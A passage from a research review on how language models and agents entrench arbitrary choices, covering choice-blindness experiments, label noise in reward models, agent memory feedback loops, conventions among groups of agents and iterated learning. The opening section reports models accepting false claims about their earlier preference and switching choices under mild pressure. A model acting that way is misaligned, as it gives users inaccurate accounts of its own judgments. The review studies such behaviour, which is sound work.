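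Nine of the fifteen models accepted this false account in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed a response as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after Wu claimed the model had preferred it.

Unlike people shown swapped photographs, the models could still see their original choice and their reasons for it in the context. Wu therefore ran another version in which the models gave only the letter of their choice. Four models accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still almost never accepted it, and one accepted it less often than before. Some models apparently relied on their written reasons to notice the contradiction, but others needed only the letter or could judge the two responses again.

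Open disagreement worked much better than deception. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly, said the other response was much better, and suggested reconsidering. The median model switched 91.4 percent of the time. This figure excludes two of the fifteen models, for which a coding error mixed the two manipulations. Models that could correctly report their choice still abandoned it under mild pressure, much as GPT-4o did when given opposing advice.

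Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more readily when their original preference was weak. That would matter for arbitrary choices, but Wu's measure of weakness is poor. It counts a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset, and a model can disagree with a label firmly. A better test would measure the strength of a preference by the probabilities the model gave the two responses before it chose.

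Newer models have also replaced several of these, and they may be better at detecting a false report. The fifteen models differ too much for any single rate to describe models in general.

### Preference labels as training data

Wu also tested people, because their choices between responses are used to train models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the comparisons, they had to justify their choice, but the page showed the response they had rejected. They reported only 9 percent of the 200 swaps.

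Their written reasons show that the swaps fooled some people more than others. In 21 percent of swaps, the reasons fitted the response on the page, so the person had apparently adopted it. In 34.5 percent, they fitted the response the person had chosen, and in 35.5 percent they were too vague to classify. Many people may have written from memory without rereading the page. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that the swaps changed their preferences.

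The result shows that people may not catch an error in how a system records their choices. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with a scoring bug that someone found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The result does not show that 91 percent of preference labels are wrong, because the workers had already recorded their real choice before the swap, and ordinary labelling involves no swaps.

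To measure the damage from such errors, Wu trained *reward models*, which learn from labelled pairs to score responses, on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10 percent of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, falling by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap fell by half at about 33 percent.

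Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels for which the two responses had the most similar scores, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40 percent of test pairs. Reversing the 30 percent with the clearest differences changed its verdict on only 23 percent. The close pairs can't all have been ties, because reversing a label between equally good responses loses no information about quality.

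Labels on true ties create a different problem. The labels roughly cancel out if annotators each choose at random, but annotators can share an arbitrary preference. In a classic experiment that Wu cites, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost.

A single model can make the labels even more one-sided. Wu ran the fifteen models at temperature zero. If a judge with a 60–40 preference for Heron labelled a thousand such ties at that setting, every label would favour Heron. A model trained on those labels could not learn that the judge's preference was slight.

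## Agents that keep a record of past decisions

A model tends to stick with an earlier answer that is still in its context, but that influence normally ends with the conversation. An agent with a memory can retrieve the same answer weeks later, during a different task. Its weights don't change between the tasks, so a past choice can affect later ones only through the stored text.

### From a finished task to the next prompt

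When an agent finishes a task, its software saves a record, usually of the task, the steps the agent took and the outcome. To find the records most likely to help with the next task, a separate model turns each task description into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software picks the records whose embeddings are closest to the new task's. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, embed the instruction together with the first 500 characters of what the agent observes, and retrieve about five records.

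The software pastes these records into the prompt, where they influence the model like any other text in its context. In Wang and colleagues' system, a short heading labels them as related past tasks and includes an instruction to treat them as evidence and adapt to the new situation.

Many systems also use a model to rewrite the records before saving them. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a benchmark for this step, reproduces an instruction modelled on Mem0, a widely used memory framework. Under this instruction, the model must write one short sentence per memory, from a list of things to save including preferences, "explicit decisions or intentions" and standing rules. It must read both the agent's and the user's sides of the conversation, and must not note where a memory came from. A saved choice made by the agent can therefore look just like one made by the user.

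### How one decision becomes a precedent

Suppose an agent has no preference between naming projects after birds and naming them after trees, and it happens to call the first one Heron. When another team asks for a name, the software retrieves the first record because the two requests are similar. The agent reads that an earlier project got a bird name and that the client accepted it, which gives it a reason, though a poor one, to choose another bird. The software stores that answer too. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which decisions determine what the system stores and what it stores shapes later decisions.

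How long the first choice matters depends on how the agent uses its records. Suppose it copies the recorded theme 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks birds or trees at random. If the software retrieves one past record at random, the first choice loses its influence very slowly. The expected share of bird names falls from 100 percent after the first project to 83 percent after 100 projects and 76 percent after 1,000.

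The result changes if the software retrieves three random records and the agent follows the majority. Let *x* be the share of bird names in a large store. Most of the three records will be birds with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³, so the next project gets a bird name with probability

0.9 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³) + 0.05.

This equals *x* when *x* is 50 percent, about 6 percent or about 94 percent. An even split is unstable because once birds have a small lead, the chance that the next name is a bird is higher than birds' current share, so the lead tends to grow. The store therefore ends up near 94 percent birds or 94 percent trees, and the first few choices largely decide which.

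Deleting the records should undo all of this, because the model itself has not changed since it named the first project. If bird names remain common after the deletion, the model favoured them from the start. This is the same control as hiding a model's first answer within a conversation.

The deletion has to be thorough, though. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a rule leaves behind the records of tasks the agent carried out under it, and any later rules it drew from those records. Adding a correction is even less reliable. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the misuse of memories, found that an outdated memory can affect an answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one.

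### Experience-following

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely three agents followed their records. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and each agent did 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each task was to the retrieved tasks and how similar the agent's output was to a stored output. For the hospital agent, they compared the task descriptions by their embeddings and the programs with a plagiarism detector for code. As the store grew and the retrieved tasks became more similar to the new ones, the agent's outputs also became more similar to the stored ones. They call this the *experience-following property* and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

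The pattern alone doesn't prove that the agents copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. Changing the content of the records is a better test. When Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved driving tasks but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones, performance improved immediately. When they added random errors to the starting records, performance dropped within 500 tasks. The stored outputs therefore affected what the agent produced.

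They also compared rules for adding and deleting records. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add every new record | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add records that a model judges to be good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add records that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
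| Same check, and delete records that repeatedly led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Agents that saved every record performed worse than agents that saved none, because they repeated their own mistakes. Deleting records that had led to poor results helped all three agents when the system could judge results accurately. When a model judged the results instead, these deletions raised the hospital agent's accuracy slightly, from 31.4 to 32.0 percent, but reduced the network agent's from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Deleting rarely retrieved records was safer. With accurate judgments, it shrank the stores by 60 to 83 percent and lowered performance by at most 1.5 percentage points.

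Filters like these remove errors, but they would not remove an arbitrary precedent. Bird names and tree names both pass a test of correctness, and a bird name that pleased the client counts as a good record. Xiong and colleagues' tasks had better and worse answers, so their results don't show how strongly an agent follows a record when two options are equally good. The agent might follow the record even more closely then, because it would have no evidence against the stored option.

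### When a record becomes a rule

An agent may write a general rule after a single result. *CaliMem* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searched for the best training data for biological models. When it tried rebalancing the data between categories while keeping a filter it already used, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent wrote in its notes that rebalancing didn't help. It read those notes before every later decision and did not try rebalancing again.

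This is close to the entrenchment of an arbitrary choice. The agent made the decision itself, the difference was small enough to have been chance, and the written conclusion kept the agent from collecting evidence that could have corrected it. But this is one example from one search. Li and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent predict each score before running the trial, so that a surprising result prompts it to check which conditions were responsible.

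Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether storing rules does harm. Their agents wrote guidance for each task from past records, then either discarded it or stored it for later use. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation and purchases in a simulated online shop.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
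| Llama 4 Scout, shop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

One possible reason is what Wang and colleagues call *error reproduction*. A bad rule leads to bad actions, the actions enter the records, and the agent later derives the same bad rule from them. They labelled a rule suspect if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Difficult tasks could make both the old rule and the new one look bad.

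If errors can be repeated this way, harmless habits probably can too, but success rates wouldn't reveal them. An agent that has started naming every project after a bird would still complete its naming tasks as often as before. To detect the habit, researchers would have to count how often the agent picks each of several equally good options.

### Memories applied where they don't belong

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant memories affect how agents carry out tasks. Each of its 105 scenarios combined a professional task, such as one in healthcare or finance, with five or six memories of a user's private life. In one, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who likes to skim novels. The scenario tests whether the agent sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" when it should be "comprehensive".

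These memories hold a user's traits, not the agent's own choices, so the experiment doesn't measure entrenchment. It tests whether a stored preference affects an unrelated decision, which entrenchment through memory would require.

Each agent did every task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. Dabas and colleagues measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the same task done without memories. Across eight models, the average share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones.

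A model rewrote each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the rates don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use. Some of the drift came from words that the memories and the tool settings shared. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories written for other scenarios about the same trait, the excess over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, so a substantial effect remained, at least for Gemini.

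The drift persisted when the agents used three common memory frameworks, including Mem0. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and saved the preference as a general instruction. An agent's own choice could lose its context in the same way. For example, "chose a bird name for the March project" could become "use bird names".

### What repeated summarizing does

Many systems repeatedly rewrite their memories to save space. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give an illustrative example of how this might strengthen a preference. A user says "I like mild spicy food." One summary shortens this to liking spicy food, a later one changes it to loving very spicy food, and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The paper reports no experiment. It does include a theorem that regular checks against the original log would limit such drift,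 assuming that each rewrite adds only a limited error and that the checks work.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked memories as they were rewritten through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. In later rounds, more of them gave the wrong date for an event or misstated whether it was planned, uncertain or completed. The second kind of error could turn a name that an agent had only considered into one it had chosen. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

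*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 reasoning puzzles, all of which it could solve without a memory. After ten rounds of merging a stream of solutions into its memory, it solved only 52.6 percent of the puzzles, even though correct solutions were available at every step. With a static memory, it still solved all of them after 50 rounds.

In *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), by contrast, 20 rounds of rewriting did not increase the share of invented content, which went from 26.6 to 24.7 percent. But the system's retention of rare facts and its performance on questions both fell by about 12 to 13 percent. Rewriting seems to lose details more reliably than it invents them, and losing a word like "mild" or "once" could be enough to strengthen a preference. None of these three studies measured the strength of a preference, so the spicy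 food example remains plausible but untested.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that drift reduces task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent. The figures come from simulating 847 workflows rather than running agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions.

### Arbitrary conventions in groups of agents

When several agents have memories, one agent's choice can also enter another's records. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. In each run, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each copy chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions and did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group typically agreed on one letter by round 15, while Llama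 2 took longer.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a random choice became a convention. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose Q 49.2 percent of the time and M 50.8 percent. If the first pair of letters matched, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time. If they didn't, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time. Agents therefore kept an arbitrary choice if it had worked and immediately gave it up if it hadn't, which suggests that merely having made the choice carried little weight.

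The groups still favoured M, even though individual agents had started without a clear preference. An agent that had played M and then Q, with a mismatch both times, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. When the letters were reversed, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. The model had a bias towards M that appeared only once it had a history to respond to. An even split on the first choice therefore does not show that a model has no prior, and a researcher could mistake a prior that appears later for the effect of early choices.

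Some conventions were also more stable than others. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the rival letter, and the share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it even without these agents, switching to the letter the model's prior favored.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the game may have been in the models' training data and that the models may be reproducing its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the favoured letter differs between models, which is hard to explain by leakage alone. Leakage could more easily explain why groups agree than which letter they agree on. Even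 without leakage, agreement is unsurprising, because the prompt rewards matching and it makes sense to repeat a letter that has just matched.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the game 432 times with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three others. They varied the shape of the network and gave the agents memories of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They also tested which of two simple rules better predicted the agents' choices. Under *fictitious play*, an agent would value a letter by how often its recent partners chose it. Under *reinforcement learning*, it would value a letter by the average payoff it received when it chose that letter.

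Suppose an agent has played Heron five times, while its partners played Heron twice and Maple three times. Under fictitious play, the two names have these values:

- Maple: 100 × 3/5 − 50 × 2/5 = 40
- Heron: 100 × 2/5 − 50 × 3/5 = 10

Under the reinforcement rule, Heron is also worth 10, because it earned 100 points twice and lost 50 three times. But Maple is worth 0, because the agent has never tried it. The agent would therefore stay with Heron under this rule, whereas it would switch to Maple under the first.

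Fictitious play predicted the choices better at every memory length, so the agents responded more to their partners' recent choices than to the payoffs of their own past choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini made the same choice as Gemini in about 95 percent of 240 sampled situations, so this behaviour is probably not specific to Gemini. But the agents were asked which letter was most likely to succeed, and a partner's past choices are the best guide to that. An agent naming a project alone has no partner to match, and its own record may be the only precedent it sees.

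Longer memories left more letters in use at the end, but their effect on how quickly that number settled depended on the network. The table shows the average number of rounds before it stopped changing much.

| Network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized, with short paths between agents | 419 | 615 |
| Centralized or tightly clustered | 926 | 190 |

The clustered groups with long memories settled fastest, but different clusters within a group often settled on different letters. Members of each cluster kept meeting one another, so their memories filled with the same local letter.

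In a group like this, deleting one agent's memory would probably not undo the convention. The agent might start again with a random letter, but after its first mismatch it would most likely adopt its partner's. To undo it, someone would have to clear every agent's memory at once, and the same model could then settle on a different letter.

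## Models trained to copy their own outputs over many generations

Deleting an agent's records undoes their influence, but a model trained on them keeps what it learned. In the simplest form of such training, a model answers a prompt many times and a copy of it learns to reproduce those answers, which nobody grades. The copy then produces answers for the next copy to learn from, and so on. Researchers who study the evolution of human language call this process *iterated learning*.

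Suppose the prompt asks for a project name, and Heron and Maple are equally good. How the model's preference between them changes over generations depends on seemingly minor details of the copying, such as whether the developers keep old data and what temperature they sample at. Four simple versions of the process have exact solutions.

### Fresh samples each round

In each round, the developers draw a new sample of the model's answers, throw away all earlier data, and train the next model until its probability of answering Heron equals Heron's share of the sample. If a model at 60 percent produces 57 Herons in 100 answers, the next model will be at 57 percent. Heron's share of the next sample will then vary around 57 percent, with no tendency to return to 60.

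The expected share stays the same, because a sample's share is right on average. Variety shrinks, however. A convenient measure of variety is *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the chance that two independent answers differ. Since the sample's share has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, the expected variety after one round is

*p* − [*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 − 1/*n*).

With *n* = 100, expected variety falls by 1 percent a round and halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually all the answers are the same, and the other name can't come back because the samples no longer contain it. The expected share of Heron is still 60 percent, so Heron becomes the only answer in 60 percent of chains and Maple in the other 40 percent. In general, an option's chance of becoming the only answer equals its starting share. From an even split with *n* = 100, this takes about 139 rounds on average.

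Biologists call the same process genetic drift when it happens to gene variants that neither help nor harm. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) compares it to flipping a biased coin, estimating the bias from the results, flipping a new coin with the estimated bias, and repeating until the coin only lands one way. Rare options tend to disappear first. An option with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the first sample of 100.

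Here *n* is the number of times this choice appears in the training data, not the size of the dataset. If 50,000 training passages include only 20 project names, the half-life is about 14 rounds. If every passage included one, the half-life would be nearly 35,000 rounds. Sampling noise therefore mainly affects choices that come up rarely.

An experimenter who averaged over many chains would find 60 percent Heron at both the start and the end, and might conclude that training had merely maintained the preference, even though every chain had ended up choosing Heron either always or never.

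### Keeping the old records

Now suppose the developers keep all the records. The model answers "Heron" in proportion to its share of the records, and each answer adds one record. This process is Pólya's urn, which also described the counting rule for people's repeated routes across a grid.

The final share depends heavily on the starting counts. With one Heron and one Maple, every final share is equally likely, so in half of all runs one name ends up with more than three-quarters of the records. With 50 of each, the first answer moves the share by only half a percentage point, and the final share falls between 40 and 60 percent in about 95 percent of runs. Neither name ever takes over completely, but the share has no tendency to return to 50 percent.

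Developers usually add data in batches. If they start with 100 evenly split records and add 100 new answers each round, expected variety falls by only about 0.6 percent in total, however many rounds follow. The final share usually lies within 8 percentage points of an even split. Discarding the old records would reduce expected variety by more than 0.6 percent in a single round.

### Learners with a prior

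A real model also has leanings that don't come from the latest data. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied chains of learners that share a prior and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what they observe.

The original example uses two languages, but naming conventions work equally well. Suppose each model must infer from a single earlier project name whether a team names its projects after birds or trees. Half the time, the name gives no clue. Otherwise it matches the team's convention 95 percent of the time. Each model starts with a 60 percent prior for birds, calculates the *posterior* (the probabilities after seeing the name), picks a convention at random with those probabilities, and produces a name for the next model.

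The model three generations after the first uses birds with probability 63 percent if the first model used birds, and 56 percent if it used trees. After five generations, the probabilities are 60.4 and 59.4 percent, so the first choice has almost no influence left.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, regardless of what the hypotheses are or how much data each learner sees. The first choice enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation. Even after the probabilities converge, the convention keeps switching, and birds are in use 60 percent of the time.

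The amount of data does affect how quickly the chain switches conventions. If names always revealed the convention and contained no errors, no model would ever switch. Plenty of good evidence has nearly the same effect. If each model saw 20 informative names instead of one, the chain would switch from trees to birds less than once in 100 million generations. The prior still determines the long-run result, but reaching it can take far longer than any series of training rounds.

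The outcome is different if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis. In the example with one name, birds would be in use 95 percent of the time, because learners would choose birds after every uninformative name. The figure would be the same for any prior between 50 and 95 percent, since it depends only on the error rate and on how often names are uninformative. The first convention still has no lasting effect, but the chain exaggerates the prior instead of matching it.

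A prior also changes the result for fresh samples. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how the psychologists Reali and Griffiths connected Bayesian iterated learning with genetic drift. Suppose a weak prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary Heron and one imaginary Maple to each sample of 100. The starting share's influence on the expected share then halves every 35 rounds, about twice as fast as drift alone reduces variety. Even a weak prior can therefore keep an accidental preference from becoming permanent.

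Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, describe the same forgetting as a failure of teaching. If training sessions have a fixed length, learners are eventually taught nothing they don't already know. Chazelle and Wang show that making each session slightly longer than the last can preserve the original lesson.

### Sampling below temperature 1

At temperature *T*, a model samples each option with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. With two options, this divides the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by *T*, so a temperature of 0.8 multiplies them by 1.25. If the next model learns the resulting probabilities exactly, sampling from it at 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25 again.

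A 55 percent preference for Heron has log-odds of about 0.20. After ten rounds, the log-odds grow to 0.20 × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 1.87, or a preference of 87 percent. The table shows how a 55 percent share changes at different temperatures.

| Rounds | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 56.2% | 55% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 64.8% | 55% | 51.6% |
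| 10 | over 99.9% | 86.6% | 55% | 50.5% |

A model that starts out choosing Heron 45 percent of the time chooses it only 13 percent of the time after ten rounds of copying at temperature 0.8. Only an exact tie stays unchanged, and samples rarely produce one. If a model with no preference gives 100 answers, one name will get at least 55 of them more than a third of the time. Copying at temperature 0.8 then enlarges that accidental lead, which can become a nearly absolute preference in about 15 further rounds. Drift alone would take a hundred or more.

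The calculation assumes exact copying, which real training rarely achieves. If each round restarts from the same original model and moves only part of the way towards the new data, the growth can stop after a small increase.

### Different starts as a test

The next table shows the four versions applied to chains that start with opposite preferences. The prior in the third row gives Heron a probability of 80 percent.

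| How the model copies | Chain began at 60% Heron | Chain began at 40% Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fresh samples each round | All Heron in 60% of chains, all Maple in 40% | All Heron in 40% of chains, all Maple in 60% |
| All records kept, starting with 100 | Usually settles between 50% and 70% | Usually settles between 30% and 50% |
| Posterior sampling with a prior | Heron 80% of the time | Heron 80% of the time |
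| Exact copying at temperature 0.8 | All Heron | All Maple |

Chance preferences become entrenched whether models train on fresh samples or kept records of their outputs. A prior removes these preferences but introduces a built-in bias. A low temperature enlarges any lead an option already has, whether that lead came from chance or from earlier training. Only the chains with a prior reach the same result from both starting points.

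Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, used this difference to test language models. They told a model how many of 10 coin tosses had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100. They simulated 10 new tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, reported the result to the model, and repeated the process from many starting counts. The model's weights didn't change, so the experiment tests how models respond to data in the context, not how training affects them.

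GPT-4o-mini behaved as if it were copying without a prior. Its chains ended at all heads or all tails, and the share that ended at all heads matched the starting proportion of heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around half heads regardless of the starting proportion, and Llama 3.1 70B settled on low numbers of heads. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it had a slight bias against predicting zero heads, which let chains escape from all tails but not from all heads.

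The same model can behave differently on another task. When asked how long a man of a given age would live, every model, including GPT-4o-mini, reached similar answers from any starting point. Results for coin tosses therefore can't be assumed to hold for project names.

The coin result is also a reason for caution about using such chains to measure priors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this method and found that the chains ended near all heads or all tails, as if the model expected coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu point out that plain copying leads to the same extremes even if the model has no such expectation.

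### The first application to language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply this theory to language models that learn from their own output. In its theorem, all learners share a prior. Each one sees examples from its predecessor, adopts the most probable hypothesis that passes a filter, and generates examples for the next learner. After enough generations, the learners become certain of a single hypothesis, which lies at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the filter allows.

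The peak may be only local, so the starting point can still affect which hypothesis wins. The theorem also requires enough examples per generation, but Ren and colleagues note that too many slow the process, as in the chain with 20 informative names. They say that bias is inevitably amplified whenever training makes a model more confident in its own samples. This claim is too strong as a general rule about copying, because a model that refits to fresh samples at temperature 1 keeps the same preference on average.

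Ren and colleagues' first experiment used a reasoning puzzle in which certain objects turn on a light. A model saw examples, guessed a rule that labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", and wrote new examples for the next generation. This all happened in context, again without changes to the weights. To plant a bias, they renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction was irrelevant to the puzzle but made the label "off" more likely for that object. When the original examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, it grew to near certainty at five of the six strengths tested.

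The next experiment tested whether checking the rules would help. It used eight original examples that fitted two rules equally well, one with the screen labelled "off" and one without. In some runs, an external program tested each proposed rule against these examples, and the model used the results to revise the rule.

| Model | Examples explained, no check | Examples explained, with check | Screen "off", no check | Screen "off", with check |
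|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older version | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 | 70% of runs | 80% of runs |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 5.6 | 7.4 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 | 7.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 20% | 30% |

Checking improved accuracy in all four models but never reduced the bias. Rejecting wrong rules couldn't have reduced it, because a rule with the screen "off" fit the examples just as well. The preference also came from a hint that stayed in the prompt, so this was a planted prior gaining strength rather than a past choice becoming entrenched.

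In a second experiment, a model invented acronyms, starting from 20 examples, of which 2 to 10 were common words. Common words made up 93 to 98 percent of the last generation when the first set had at least 4 of them, and 44 percent when it had only 2. This looks like convergence on a prior, because if copying had simply increased the share of whichever kind was in the majority, common words would have become rarer in the chains that started with fewer than half. A filter that passed on only uncommon words held the final share of common words to between 22 and 50 percent, so selection can counteract a prior when someone knows which preference to select against.

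Ren and colleagues also changed a model's weights, training Llama 2 7B with DPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training favoured the best over the worst. Responses grew much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instructing the judge to favour concise answers slowed the growth, but too strong a preference for brevity made the responses less helpful. This experiment supports the theory less directly than the other two experiments, because the judge may have been biased towards long answers, and rewarding some responses over others can strengthen a preference in ways that copying doesn't.

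### Ten generations of Llama 2 and Mistral

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested pure copying in two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 text passages, had it write 50,000 continuations, and used these to train the next generation, for ten generations. They reinitialized every generation from the original model. They sampled at temperature 0.8 and ran each condition five times.

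The experiment compared three filters. The first kept all the text, the second kept a random 70 percent, and the third kept the 70 percent that a larger Llama model scored highest. That model scored each passage on whether it was coherent and whether a reader could answer questions about it and summarize it. The table gives results for Llama 2. Systematicity measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

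| Measure | At the start | After 10 generations, no filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Systematicity | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new sentence combinations | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Without a filter, the models increasingly wrote forms such as "wringed" and "swimmed", and the number of different words they used fell from about 28,400 to 14,200. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Systematicity rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell. Mistral showed the same pattern, with somewhat slower losses.

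The random filter made almost no difference, which fits the calculation for fresh samples. Reducing 50,000 passages to 35,000 hardly changes the sampling noise for anything common. The quality filter preserved much more variety, but it selected for clear text. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether this filter also preserved variety in choices between equally good options.

Two results suggest that the chains were moving towards a shared prior. First, runs that began with artificial text with a completely regular grammar had a starting systematicity of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for natural text. After ten generations without a filter, they had fallen to 0.33, close to the 0.31 reached from natural text. Second, the five repeated runs became more alike, with a measure of the difference between their outputs falling from 0.042 to 0.019. If training had mainly locked in accidental patterns, the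 runs should have moved apart.

This evidence concerns broad features of language, which appear thousands of times in the training text. A rarer choice, such as a project name, could still drift in a different direction in each run without noticeably changing these measures.

The low temperature may also have contributed. It sharpens the model's output distribution, pushing every run towards whatever the original model favoured, which would also make the runs more alike. The share of regular verb forms still rose from 0.62 to 0.81 at temperature 1, and reached 0.92 at 0.5, so temperature alone doesn't explain the change. But by default the models also used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely words at each step. If this stayed on at temperature 1, it would have caused some sharpening there too.

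### Model collapse and the value of old data

Most research on models that copy themselves has been about declining quality, not arbitrary preferences. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the term *model collapse* widely known. In their account, a model first loses rare outputs and later produces a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original data. They also showed mathematically that the result for Heron and Maple with fresh samples holds for any number of options.

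They also repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text that the previous generation of the model had produced. Its performance on the original text got worse, but only slightly when each round included a random 10 percent of the original data. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so acts like a low temperature. Sampling noise was therefore probably not the only cause of the decline.

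Later work showed that the outcome depends largely on whether new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved for linear models that error grows without limit if each round's data replace the last, but stays below a fairly small constant if the data accumulate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even though the original data's share of the total falls towards zero.

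Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered replacing the old data each round with a larger set of purely synthetic data. Error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. For Heron and Maple, if the first round had 100 answers, the second 200 and so on, variety would take roughly 10³⁰ rounds to halve.

Repeated copying can produce structure as well as degradation. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that, in a simplified kind of neural network, successive generations can settle on a stable and well-structured dataset. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) argue that text that looks like junk may be adapted to the model's preferences instead of people's. In their experiments, pairs of players developed an artificial vocabulary through a communication game. Vocabularies from pairs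 of language models varied less than those from pairs of people, while mixed pairs produced vocabularies closer to the human ones.

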